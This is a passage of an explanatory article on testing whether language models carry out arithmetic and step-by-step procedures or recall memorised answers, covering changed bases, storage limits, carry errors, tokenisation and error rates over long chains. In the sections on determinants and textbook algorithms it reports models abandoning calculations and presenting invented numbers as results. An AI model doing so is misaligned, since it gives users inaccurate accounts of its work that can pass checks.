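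Both formulas take one multiplication and one addition. On the same inputs, GPT-4 scored 33% with the common formula and 0% with the rare one. The formulas give different answers for the same input, and some numbers are more common in text than others, so McCoy and colleagues also chose inputs that made the correct answers the same for both. GPT-4 then scored 44% with the common formula and 0% with the rare one, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

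The models may not have been executing either formula. Web pages often print a temperature in both units, as McCoy and colleagues point out, so a model could have recalled some of the Celsius-Fahrenheit pairs. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish recalling answers from having practised the procedure. It does show that a correct Fahrenheit conversion was poor evidence that these models could multiply by a fraction and add a constant.

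A score of 0% also doesn't prove that a model fell back on the common formula. For an input of 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 with the common formula. With the rare formula it answered 457.6, but the correct answer was 490.2, and falling back would have given 622.4 again. Since 328 × 7/5 is 459.2, the model may have made a small error in the product and forgotten to add 31.

### What changed with reasoning models

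In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it on five of their pairs of common and rare tasks, including the two formulas. Earlier models had shown large gaps on at least some pairs, but o1-preview scored about the same on both tasks in every pair. It scored 99.9% on forming a word from the second letters of a list of words, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%.

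With scores this high, a remaining weakness might not show, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the lists into alphabetical order than into reverse order. An accuracy gap also returned between a cipher that shifts letters by the usual 13 places and one that shifts them by 12, but only when the hidden message was an unlikely sentence. o1 used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and the letter task, even where its accuracy was the same. Neither accuracy nor token use differed clearly between the two formulas, so there was no sign that familiarity still mattered in the one numerical task.

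Open reasoning models tested in 2026 still had trouble with larger calculations under a changed rule. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these models addition and multiplication problems in base 10 and base 7, with numbers of 1 to 10 digits. The base-7 addition prompt states that digits run from 0 to 6 and that a column carries when its sum reaches 7. Each model had 32 attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length.

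In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. Base 7 has a smaller multiplication table than base 10, with 15 products of digits above 1 instead of 36. But a limit of 10,240 tokens may have contributed to the failures, because base-7 multiplication took an average of 7,391 tokens per attempt and many attempts probably reached the limit.

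Repeated attempts also help distinguish falling back on the old rule from making slips with the new one. A model that always adds in base 10 will get a base-7 sum wrong on all 32 attempts, whereas one that uses base 7 but makes slips will sometimes get it right. The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If each attempt at each problem had an 8% chance of success, about 93% of the problems would be solved within 32 attempts, so the model failed mostly because it was unreliable. The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, and we can't tell why from the scores alone.

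Single answers can be sorted the same way. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities* includes an example in which DeepSeek-V3 gets the base-5 sum 411 + 421200 wrong.

The model answered 422211. The answer key in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) has 422111, and decimal addition would give 421611. The model carried correctly in base 5 but wrote one wrong digit, so this was a slip rather than a return to decimal addition.

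A model can also reach the correct answer without using the rule being tested. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a reply to the base-7 sum 66 + 50 that converts the numbers to decimal 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts the total back to 146 in base 7. The answer is right, but this part of the working never uses the base-7 carry. To test the carry rule, an evaluator would have to ask for the digit and the carry in each column.

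### Redefining plus and minus

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GSM8K+, a version of GSM8K that keeps each story and its numbers but gives the four arithmetic operators new meanings. These meanings appear in the prompt and differ from problem to problem. Each operator becomes a linear combination of its two inputs, so "a + b" could mean a + 2b, and "a − b" could mean 2a − b.

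The four models tested are small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Without further training, and using a method that explores several partial solutions and backtracks, they solved an average of 4% of GSM8K+ and 51% of MATH. After training on written solutions that use the redefined operators, they scored between 8% and 37% on GSM8K+. The best results, 27% to 44%, came from models trained to write the solution as a graph of operations, which a program then executed.

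These scores are hard to interpret as failures to follow a rule. The main results include no score for ordinary GSM8K, so the size of the drop is unknown. A model can also get a different answer from the answer key because it set up the problem sensibly but in a different order. The toy problem from GSM8K has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings out of 62 toys. A solver can add the three numbers and subtract the total from 62, or subtract them from 62 one at a time. Ordinary arithmetic gives 14 both ways, but with the two example operators above, the first method gives 59 and the second gives 347.

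Senatorov and colleagues also ran a contamination check, which counts how often the model finds a question less probable when other questions from the same set come before it. They take such a drop as a sign of memorisation. Qwen3-4B scored 28.2% on GSM8K and 0% on GSM8K+. The 0% is only limited evidence against memorisation, because earlier GSM8K+ questions show the model the unusual format, which should make the next question more probable whether or not the model has memorised its story. The new operators are a stronger safeguard, because they make most of the old answers wrong.

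### Is a changed rule simply harder?

The main objection to all these tests is that the new rule may require more work, and that people also do worse with unfamiliar rules. Extra work would spoil the comparison, as it did when Guo and colleagues compared hill climbing with gradient descent. The tests are meant to detect difficulty that comes only from unfamiliarity, so that difficulty doesn't spoil the comparison.

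Wu and colleagues accept that they could not match difficulty perfectly. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. The way they selected sums also gave every base-9 problem a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit decimal sums have none. But the carries alone can't explain the gap, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 decimal sums right when it answered immediately.

Comparing the unusual bases with each other is more useful. GPT-4 did much better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have done at least as well in 9 and 11, because base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, and base 11 needs only one new digit where base 16 needs six. But programmers use bases 8 and 16, which therefore appear more often in text.

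McCoy and colleagues found a similar control in sorting. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Reversal itself does not seem to explain the gap, because with numbers the model scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. In a large collection of web text, "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", while the frequencies for the two number orders differed by a factor of only 1.5.

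If a model is merely unused to a rule, a few worked examples in the prompt should improve its accuracy a great deal. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums after different numbers of examples, each with its columns and carries written out.

| Base | No examples | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 79.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
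| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 68.4% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. But the gap in base 9 shrank from 60 points to 11.5 without further training, which is at least as notable. GPT-4 could evidently do most of these sums, and its first score understated that ability. Some of the gain could come from copying, however. Sixteen examples contain 32 column sums, and base 9 has only 45 different pairs of digits, so the prompt may already have included many of the column sums the model needed.

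Wu and colleagues suggest that people may do worse under a time limit but can generalise to new conditions when they have time to think and revise. This is a hypothesis, as they did not test people on the same problems. The comparison with people also matters less when deciding whether a model suits a particular job. If a company needs a model to apply an unpublished update rule, a model that keeps reverting to the published one is unsuitable, even if many people would make the same mistake.

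The two-point problem allows all three controls. Swapping the slopes for w and b changes the rule without adding arithmetic. If accuracy falls as much with the swap as with the square roots, the extra calculation is not the main cause. A comprehension check could have the model apply the square-root rule to a slope of −9. An answer of −3 shows comprehension, while −9 suggests a fallback to the usual rule. Practice examples should use other points, so that the model can copy the layout but not the values. The prompt should also state that the unusual rule is deliberate, because a model may otherwise treat it as a mistake and correct it.

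### Taking the familiar method away

Researchers can try to remove a rule that a model has already learned, a technique called unlearning, instead of inventing one it has never seen. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this with 20 standard algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They trained each of three models on questions about the target algorithm and rewarded readable replies that revealed nothing about it. Afterwards, their answers showed no knowledge of the algorithm on 90% to 96% of test questions.

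The researchers then set a programming problem that needed the missing algorithm, with a time limit that slower methods would exceed. The model could run code, submit solutions and revise them after feedback. It received no help, a general hint, or a step-by-step description of the algorithm in words.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
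| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, no model ever recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms. Of the 12 algorithms whose standard exercises a programming site rates as easier, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but no model recovered any of the 6 rated harder. In a separate experiment without unlearning, Zhao and colleagues only prevented models from writing the algorithm's name, and the success rate still fell by 19% to 39%. The name seems to help models recall the rest of the method.

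Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent such algorithms, because unlearning may leave some knowledge behind. But the training could also push the scores too low, because a model rewarded for not revealing an algorithm may avoid writing it even when it could work it out. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving programming tasks out of the unlearning data, and the large gains from hints suggest that most of the coding ability survived. The gains were uneven, though, and even with a step-by-step description, no model solved more than 19% of the tasks for Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once.

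The scores with a step-by-step description are more relevant to execution than the reinvention scores. They show that models with little direct recall of an algorithm can often turn a description of it into working code. The models had to follow the procedure closely enough to write it as code, but an interpreter ran that code, so they did not have to carry out the procedure on the numbers themselves.

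## Larger numbers and more variables

An evaluator can also keep the same rule and make the problem bigger by separately increasing the digits per number, the number of variables or the number of steps. Adding digits is the easiest way to rule out a stored table of answers, because one more digit in each of two numbers multiplies the number of possible problems by 100.

### The size of a table of sums

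The 9,000 four-digit numbers make 81 million ordered pairs to add, and the eight-digit numbers make 8.1 × 10¹⁵. To store a sum, a model needs enough bits (yes-or-no choices) to distinguish it from every other possible sum. Two four-digit numbers can have 17,999 different sums, so storing each one takes log₂ 17,999, or about 14 bits. Storing the sum of two eight-digit numbers takes about 27 bits.

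Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Such sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. With 2,048 possible tokens, each token holds 11 bits and each sequence holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many of these bits a trained model had stored, and enlarged the dataset until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could store about 3.6 × 10¹² bits.

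| Digits per number | Ordered pairs | Bits for all the sums | Compared with a trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.1 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 0.03% of its storage |
| 5 | 8.1 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4% of its storage |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 5 times too big |
| 8 | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 62,000 times too big |

The storage figure is rough. The networks in this experiment had at most 20 million weights, and Morris and colleagues call their result a lower bound because training may not find the best way to store the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 2 bits per weight for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for another family of small models. The result for eight digits holds regardless, because even if each weight has 16 bits and all of them store part of the table, the table is still about 14,000 times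 too big.

The size of the training text also limits how many sums a model could memorise. Even if every token in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's were a separate eight-digit sum, the corpus would cover less than 0.1% of the pairs, so a model that reliably adds random eight-digit numbers is not looking up finished sums. For four-digit numbers, storage limits don't rule out a complete table. Such a table is still unlikely, but only because the training text would have to contain most of the 81 million sums.

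A model can also have room for a table without having one. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small open models on all 8,991 products of numbers with one or two digits. A table of those products takes about 120,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the two billion weights of Qwen3.5-2B could hold about 60,000 such tables, yet the model got a third of the products wrong.

### Stored facts combined by a method

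The counting argument rules out a table of finished answers, but a model can still rely on memory for the individual steps. People do this when they add by the schoolbook method. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and anyone who has memorised them can add numbers of any length by working from right to left. This counts as execution, because each column's result depends on the carry from the column before.

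A model could also store larger pieces. Storing every sum of two three-digit groups takes about 11 million bits, or 3 million weights, and the model would then only have to carry from one group to the next.

A model can get the individual steps of a calculation right and still fail to combine the results. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with 10.6 million weights that added two numbers almost perfectly but got no multi-digit multiplications right. For 983 × 43, it correctly split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3, then computed 900 × 40 as 36,000 by multiplying 9 × 4 and appending three zeros. In problems like this, it typically went wrong on the last line, where the format it had learned required it to add as many as nine partial products at once.

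### Errors in long additions

Errors can show whether a model is using a method of this kind. In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They used random numbers and told the models to write only the answer. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models were already making errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result.

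Two kinds of error were especially common:

- Misalignment: the model shifts one number sideways before adding. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. An answer that begins 567900 fits 5,555,550 + 123,456 instead.
- Close carry: the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, the right-hand column adds up to 10, so a model that misses the carry writes 2 as the first digit.

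Carry errors and misaligned numbers together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, and the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

Random errors would rarely produce either pattern. Bie and colleagues count a misalignment only if at least the first six digits match a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. A random wrong digit would pass as a close carry about 2% of the time, because only one column in five is that close to the threshold and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits.

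Failed recall doesn't explain these errors either. A model that recalled finished sums wouldn't align columns or carry digits, so it couldn't make mistakes in those steps. If it retrieved the sum of a similar pair of numbers, one digit might be off by one, but there is no reason for this to happen mainly next to columns that add up to 9 or 10. We would expect these errors from a model that works through the digits and makes mistakes at the steps that are easiest to get wrong. The case is less complete for GPT-5, because more than a third of its errors fit neither pattern.

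However, the method probably differs from the schoolbook one. A model writes the leftmost digit of its answer first, so unless it has already worked out the sum, it has to anticipate carries from columns further right. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a quantity called carry potential. If the next two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its mistakes clustered where the potential was close to a whole number, so that a small error in estimating it would change the carry.

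Close carries also seem to fail roughly independently of each other. If each one fails with probability p, the probability that a model gets a sum with n close carries right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and compared the position of the first error with the formula's prediction. Gemma 3 27B matched it closely. Several other models did better than predicted on the last close carry. If p is 1%, a model would handle 99% of close carries correctly but still get about 14% of these sums wrong.

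### How a model reads digits

Some errors depend on tokenisation, which splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Qwen models read each digit as a separate token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. GPT-5's tokeniser also groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78.

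Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end, so it sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. The most common misalignment also matched the apparent token size. Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to process three digits at a time, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to process single digits, most often shifted it by one.

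A drop in accuracy from nine digits to ten could therefore come mostly from the leftover digit rather than the extra column. An evaluator can avoid this by using only numbers whose length is divisible by three. Splitting every number into single digits may not fix the problem, because the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall.

Tokenisation can determine whether a model learns reusable facts about numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two ways of splitting numbers into tokens for six-digit addition. Researchers could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from the network's internal representation when the model used three-digit tokens, but not when most six-digit numbers had their own token. One likely reason is that giving each of nearly a million numbers its own token hides the fact that numbers like 412,365 and 412,366 share five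 digits.

Representing a number as a single token works well if the token encodes the number's value. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) built each token from the number's binary form. Small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

### Multiplication and the newest models

As numbers get longer, the work of multiplying them grows much faster than the work of adding them. Adding two eight-digit numbers takes eight column sums, while schoolbook multiplication takes 64 single-digit multiplications plus the additions to combine the results.

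Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measure the work in a multiplication by its arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in both factors times the number of nonzero digits. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36 and 8 × 2 = 16 for 4,000 × 3,000, because zeros add length but very little work. They gave models 10,000 problems as text and as images, and gave some models audio versions too. Models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, so most of the errors came from the calculation.

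They then fitted a curve to each model's results. The table uses the curves for ordinary digits in text to estimate accuracy when both factors have the same length and contain no zeros.

| Model | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 91% | 18% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 90% | 21% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 98% | 67% | 3% |
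| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 97% | 72% | 8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in this range. Its accuracy began to fall only when Balter and colleagues gave it much larger problems, at a load of about 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models.

How much working a model writes out probably explains much of the difference between models and between studies. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, models that wrote little or no working did very poorly on multiplication, while those that did well on hard calculations used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% with factors of up to eight digits, and that every model failed at 15 digits.

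The newest results come from *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal check updated in June 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all seven problems correctly on all five attempts, including the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025. This is clear progress, but weak evidence that the models computed the answers. Several of the other problems also use digits in order, and people often choose such numbers for demonstrations, so the products may well be in the training data. The same problems had also been online for a year. Random nine-digit factors would have been just as easy to use and would have made recall practically impossible.

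When small models answer multiplications immediately, their errors look more like those of a shortcut. In Bolton and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were only 1.1% off on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. A model that estimated the size of the product and separately worked out a few of its properties would make errors like these. The odd-even pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

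### More variables in the loss

Adding variables to a loss gives a model more calculations to do and more values to read and copy. If we fit a formula with k inputs and a constant to n points, one gradient step takes nk multiplications for the predictions, nk for the slopes and k + 1 to apply the learning rate.

| Points | Inputs per point | Values to read | Multiplications in one step | New parameters to write |
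|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 55 | 85 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 561 | 1,011 | 11 |

The first row is the two-point problem.

How fast the work grows depends on whether the variables affect each other. In the two-point problem, the slope for w is 5w + 3b − 13 and the slope for b is 3w + 2b − 8, so each depends on both parameters. With k variables linked in this way, the slopes take k² multiplications, or 2,304 for 48 variables. In the loss that Guo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, each slope depends on only one guess, so 48 variables are 48 small, separate problems.

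Linked variables also make shortcuts harder. To find the best values of ten linked parameters directly, a model has to solve ten equations together, which is more work than taking a gradient step.

*LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and J., 2026) tested ten models on square matrices (grids of numbers) with 3, 4 and 5 rows. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers takes 9, 16 or 25 multiplications, none of which depends on another. This is also the main calculation in a gradient step with linked variables. Accuracy on this task stayed nearly perfect at all three sizes, so five variables alone should not be difficult for models like these.

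The determinant, a single number calculated from the whole matrix, was much harder. The standard expansion breaks it into smaller determinants, 3 for a matrix with 3 rows and 60 for one with 5. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B solved at least 98% of the smallest problems and at most 12% of the largest, although the method was the same. They evidently knew the method, so a test using only the smallest matrices would have greatly overestimated how well they could carry it out.

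The type of error also changed. Across all the tasks, wrong signs were the most common error with 3 rows. With 5 rows, 47% of the wrong answers came from models that had abandoned the calculation and made up a result. Some invented answers would pass a partial check. For example, a matrix's eigenvalues, another set of numbers calculated from it, must add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and 9 of the 20 invented sets sampled did.

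When there are hundreds of values, copying them can itself introduce errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that leading models copied long strings less accurately as length increased, and did especially badly when parts of the string repeated. Random strings are much easier to copy, according to work summarised in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026). When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another.

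Even rare copying errors add up. A model that copies each value correctly 99.9% of the time will copy all 561 values in the largest fit without error only 57% of the time. An evaluator can measure copying accuracy separately by asking the model to repeat the data and the starting parameters without updating anything. Varied values are also less likely to be miscopied than long runs of zeros.

Small problems are the weakest test of execution because they don't rule out any other explanation for a correct answer. A table of the one-step answers to all 79 usable single-digit versions of the two-point problem takes fewer than 1,000 bits. A wrong answer is still informative, because overload can't have caused it. With 50 points and 10 inputs, a fully correct step is strong evidence that the model did the calculation, but a failure could come from errors in copying or multiplication, or from a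 limit on the reply's length.

An evaluator can separate these causes by changing either the length of the numbers or the number of inputs, but not both at once. Changing the points to (1, 482,619) and (2, 735,041) lengthens the numbers but keeps two parameters and the same six multiplications. Adding single-digit inputs increases the number of values but keeps each one short. If accuracy falls only with the longer numbers, the likely cause is arithmetic or tokenisation. If it falls only with the added inputs, the copying test shows whether the model lost track of the values before calculating.

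## Longer procedures

An evaluator can also make a problem larger by adding steps. Putting the whole procedure in the prompt ensures that the model doesn't fail for lack of the method. The evaluator then changes only the number of steps and records how often the model reaches the right result.

### Algorithms described in words

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They wrote out 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, including sorting, searching and route-finding, as numbered instructions in plain English. GPT-4 solved all ten random problems for each of 26 algorithms, which need little more than comparisons, addition and whole-number multiplication.

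GPT-4 solved none of the problems for the other four procedures, which involve heavier arithmetic. One of these was least squares, which directly calculates the best-fitting line through a set of points. GPT-4 followed the instructions in order, but where a step needed a long calculation, it wrote down a plausible decimal and carried on as if that were the result. Answers within 0.1 counted as correct, so small rounding errors don't explain the failures.

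Zheng and colleagues argue that GPT-4 had not memorised the answers. The inputs were random, and accuracy on the 26 algorithms fell to 65.4% when Python code replaced the natural-language instructions, even though such code is common online and the wording of the instructions was not. The Python comparison is the weaker evidence, because the natural-language instructions also required the model to print intermediate values. All the algorithms were well known, so GPT-4 may have known how to run them before it read the instructions.

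### Randomly generated procedures

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, avoid famous algorithms by generating the procedures at random. Each one starts from two inputs, S1 and S2, and every step combines two earlier values. In one of their five-step examples, the inputs are 8 and 7:

- Step 1: S3 = S1 + S2 = 15
- Step 2: S4 = S3 − S2 = 8
- Step 3: S5 = S4 − S2 = 1
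- Step 4: S6 = S4 − S2 = 1
- Step 5: S7 = S2 + S5 = 8

Panda and colleagues generated 55,000 problems with 5 to 95 steps, in which the model has to return the last value. They tested 15 open models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion weights. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. Across all lengths, the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 60% and the worst, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 1.5%. The study included no commercial frontier models.

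Average accuracy fell by a further 23.85 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the previous step. Allowing earlier values can leave some steps unused, as with S6 above, so the model may have less to compute. The drop therefore suggests that finding the right earlier value is a separate difficulty.

The test doesn't cleanly separate length from the other axes of problem scale. In the problems that use only multiplication, the median answer has 32 digits and the largest has 191, and answers must match to three decimal places. A model that fails such a problem may have followed every step and got one digit wrong. Average scores were 34.74 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

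Some long problems also have shortcuts. In the example above, everything cancels and the answer is the first input, x. The example in the prompt combines each new value with the second input, y. If the addition-only problems follow the same pattern, the result after 95 steps is x + 95y, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The largest answer in those problems, 9,560, is consistent with this pattern, since x + 95y can't exceed 9,600 when both inputs are at most 100. If the multiplication problems work the same way, the product of inputs below 1 usually shrinks to 0.000 long before step 95.

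### Missing and premature answers

Many replies contained no readable answer. The share with a readable answer fell by an average of 24.63 points between 5 and 95 steps. Accuracy fell by 43 points, so missing answers can explain at most about 25 of those points, and wrong answers must explain the rest. Later corrections almost never helped. When Panda and colleagues counted a reply as correct if any of its answers was right, average accuracy rose by only about 0.03 points.

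Other replies stopped early. For two of the models, the share of replies with the right number of written steps fell by more than 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest problems. This count is a poor measure of what a model computed because it relies on finding labels such as "Step 4" in the text, and the top-scoring model, gpt-oss-120b, often gave its answer without writing any steps.

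Premature answers are easier to interpret. On the example above, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 12, worked through the steps to 8, then gave 12 again. The working is correct, but the final answer does not follow from it. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it requires every intermediate value but forbids any text besides the answer.

The prompt may also have lowered the score of Olmo-3-7B-Think, which was 2%. In one published reply to the same problem, it answered 42, the number in the prompt's example of correct formatting. In another excerpt, it carried out every step and reached 8. Its score is therefore very weak evidence about whether it can do the arithmetic.

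### What a constant error rate predicts

The simplest model of a long procedure assumes that a language model has the same probability p of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it completes 5 steps correctly 95% of the time and 95 steps 38% of the time. Carries that occur close together in long additions roughly follow the same formula.

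Panda and colleagues' averages do not fit a constant success rate per step, p. To get 63% accuracy at 5 steps, p must be about 0.9117, which would give 0.015% at 95 steps, but the observed average is 20%. The table shows two ways to get the observed figures.

| Assumption | 5 steps | 45 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, p = 0.99 | 95% | 64% | 38% |
| One model, p = 0.9117 | 63% | 1.6% | 0.015% |
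| Average of two models, p = 0.99 and p = 0.79 | 63% | 32% | 19% |
| One model, p = 0.9873, with 33% of replies failing at any length | 63% | 38% | 20% |

In the third row, each model follows the formula exactly but their average doesn't. The weaker model fails almost every problem beyond 20 steps, so the average then depends almost entirely on the stronger one. Mixing easy and hard operations has the same effect. In the last row, a third of the replies fail for a reason unrelated to the number of steps, such as a misplaced answer, so the 5-step score makes each step look less reliable than it is. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to plot each model and operation separately and count unreadable replies in a separate category.

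The formula also works in reverse. If we set pⁿ equal to a success rate s and solve for n, we get the number of steps a model can complete at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. A model with p = 0.999 has the same chance of completing 693. On a one-step test, the two models would differ by only 0.9 percentage points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that short tests can hide progress.

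### When a model can see its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a value from −99 to 99, and asked them to keep a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The prompt supplies the values and the order of the words, so the model only has to look up each value and add it.

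In the first experiment, each message named one word and the model replied with the new total, without writing out its working. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 messages. At a constant success rate of 99% per message, that drop would have taken 69 messages. The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers, so the difficulty came from combining the two while keeping track of the total.

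The success rate of individual updates also fell as the conversation went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that had a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on the 100th message. With no errors in the history, models with more than 200 billion weights stayed almost perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Length was the same in each case, so the earlier mistakes must have made further mistakes more likely.

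Qwen3 models trained to reason at length were an exception. Their accuracy on the 100th message stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their working made no reference to earlier answers, so they may have avoided the mistakes instead of learning to resist them. Removing old messages from the conversation also helped models without this training.

In another experiment, the models received all the words in one message and could write out their working. The table shows the largest number of words for which each model gave the right total at least 80% of the time, and the success rate per step that this would imply if p were constant.

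| Model | Steps | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 lasted five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet, although their implied success rates differ by only 0.04 points. The counts are approximate because each model was tested on only 20 to 50 problems, and an 80% score on that many has a standard error of 6 to 9 points.

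A right total doesn't prove that a model carried out the additions in order. In a list of 2,176 words drawn from a set of 100, each word appears about 22 times, so a model could count the repeats and multiply. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the additions need not happen one after another, so they ran a second version in which the model multiplies small grids of numbers, where the order matters. Written working again allowed much longer chains.

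### Following rules without arithmetic

A model keeping a running total can add wrongly or lose track of the total. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) removes the arithmetic by using finite-state machines. Such a machine is in one of a fixed set of states, and rules give the next state for each combination of current state and action. For example, the action "red" might lead from the state "cat" to the state "desk". The words have no natural connection, so a model can't guess the next state from their meaning.

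The study compares two machines with 80 rules each. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still right 100% of the time on the machine with 40 states and 2 actions, but only about 50% of the time on the one with 2 states and 40 actions. The second machine has fewer states to track, so Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble picking the right rule from the 40 that begin with the same state.

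The 50% figure is ambiguous. If a run counts as correct only while every state so far has been right, 50% implies about 98.6% success per step. But if the score checks only the current state, a model that had completely lost track would also get about 50% by guessing between two states. On either reading, the comparison shows that two procedures of the same length, with no arithmetic and equally long lists of rules, can differ greatly in difficulty.

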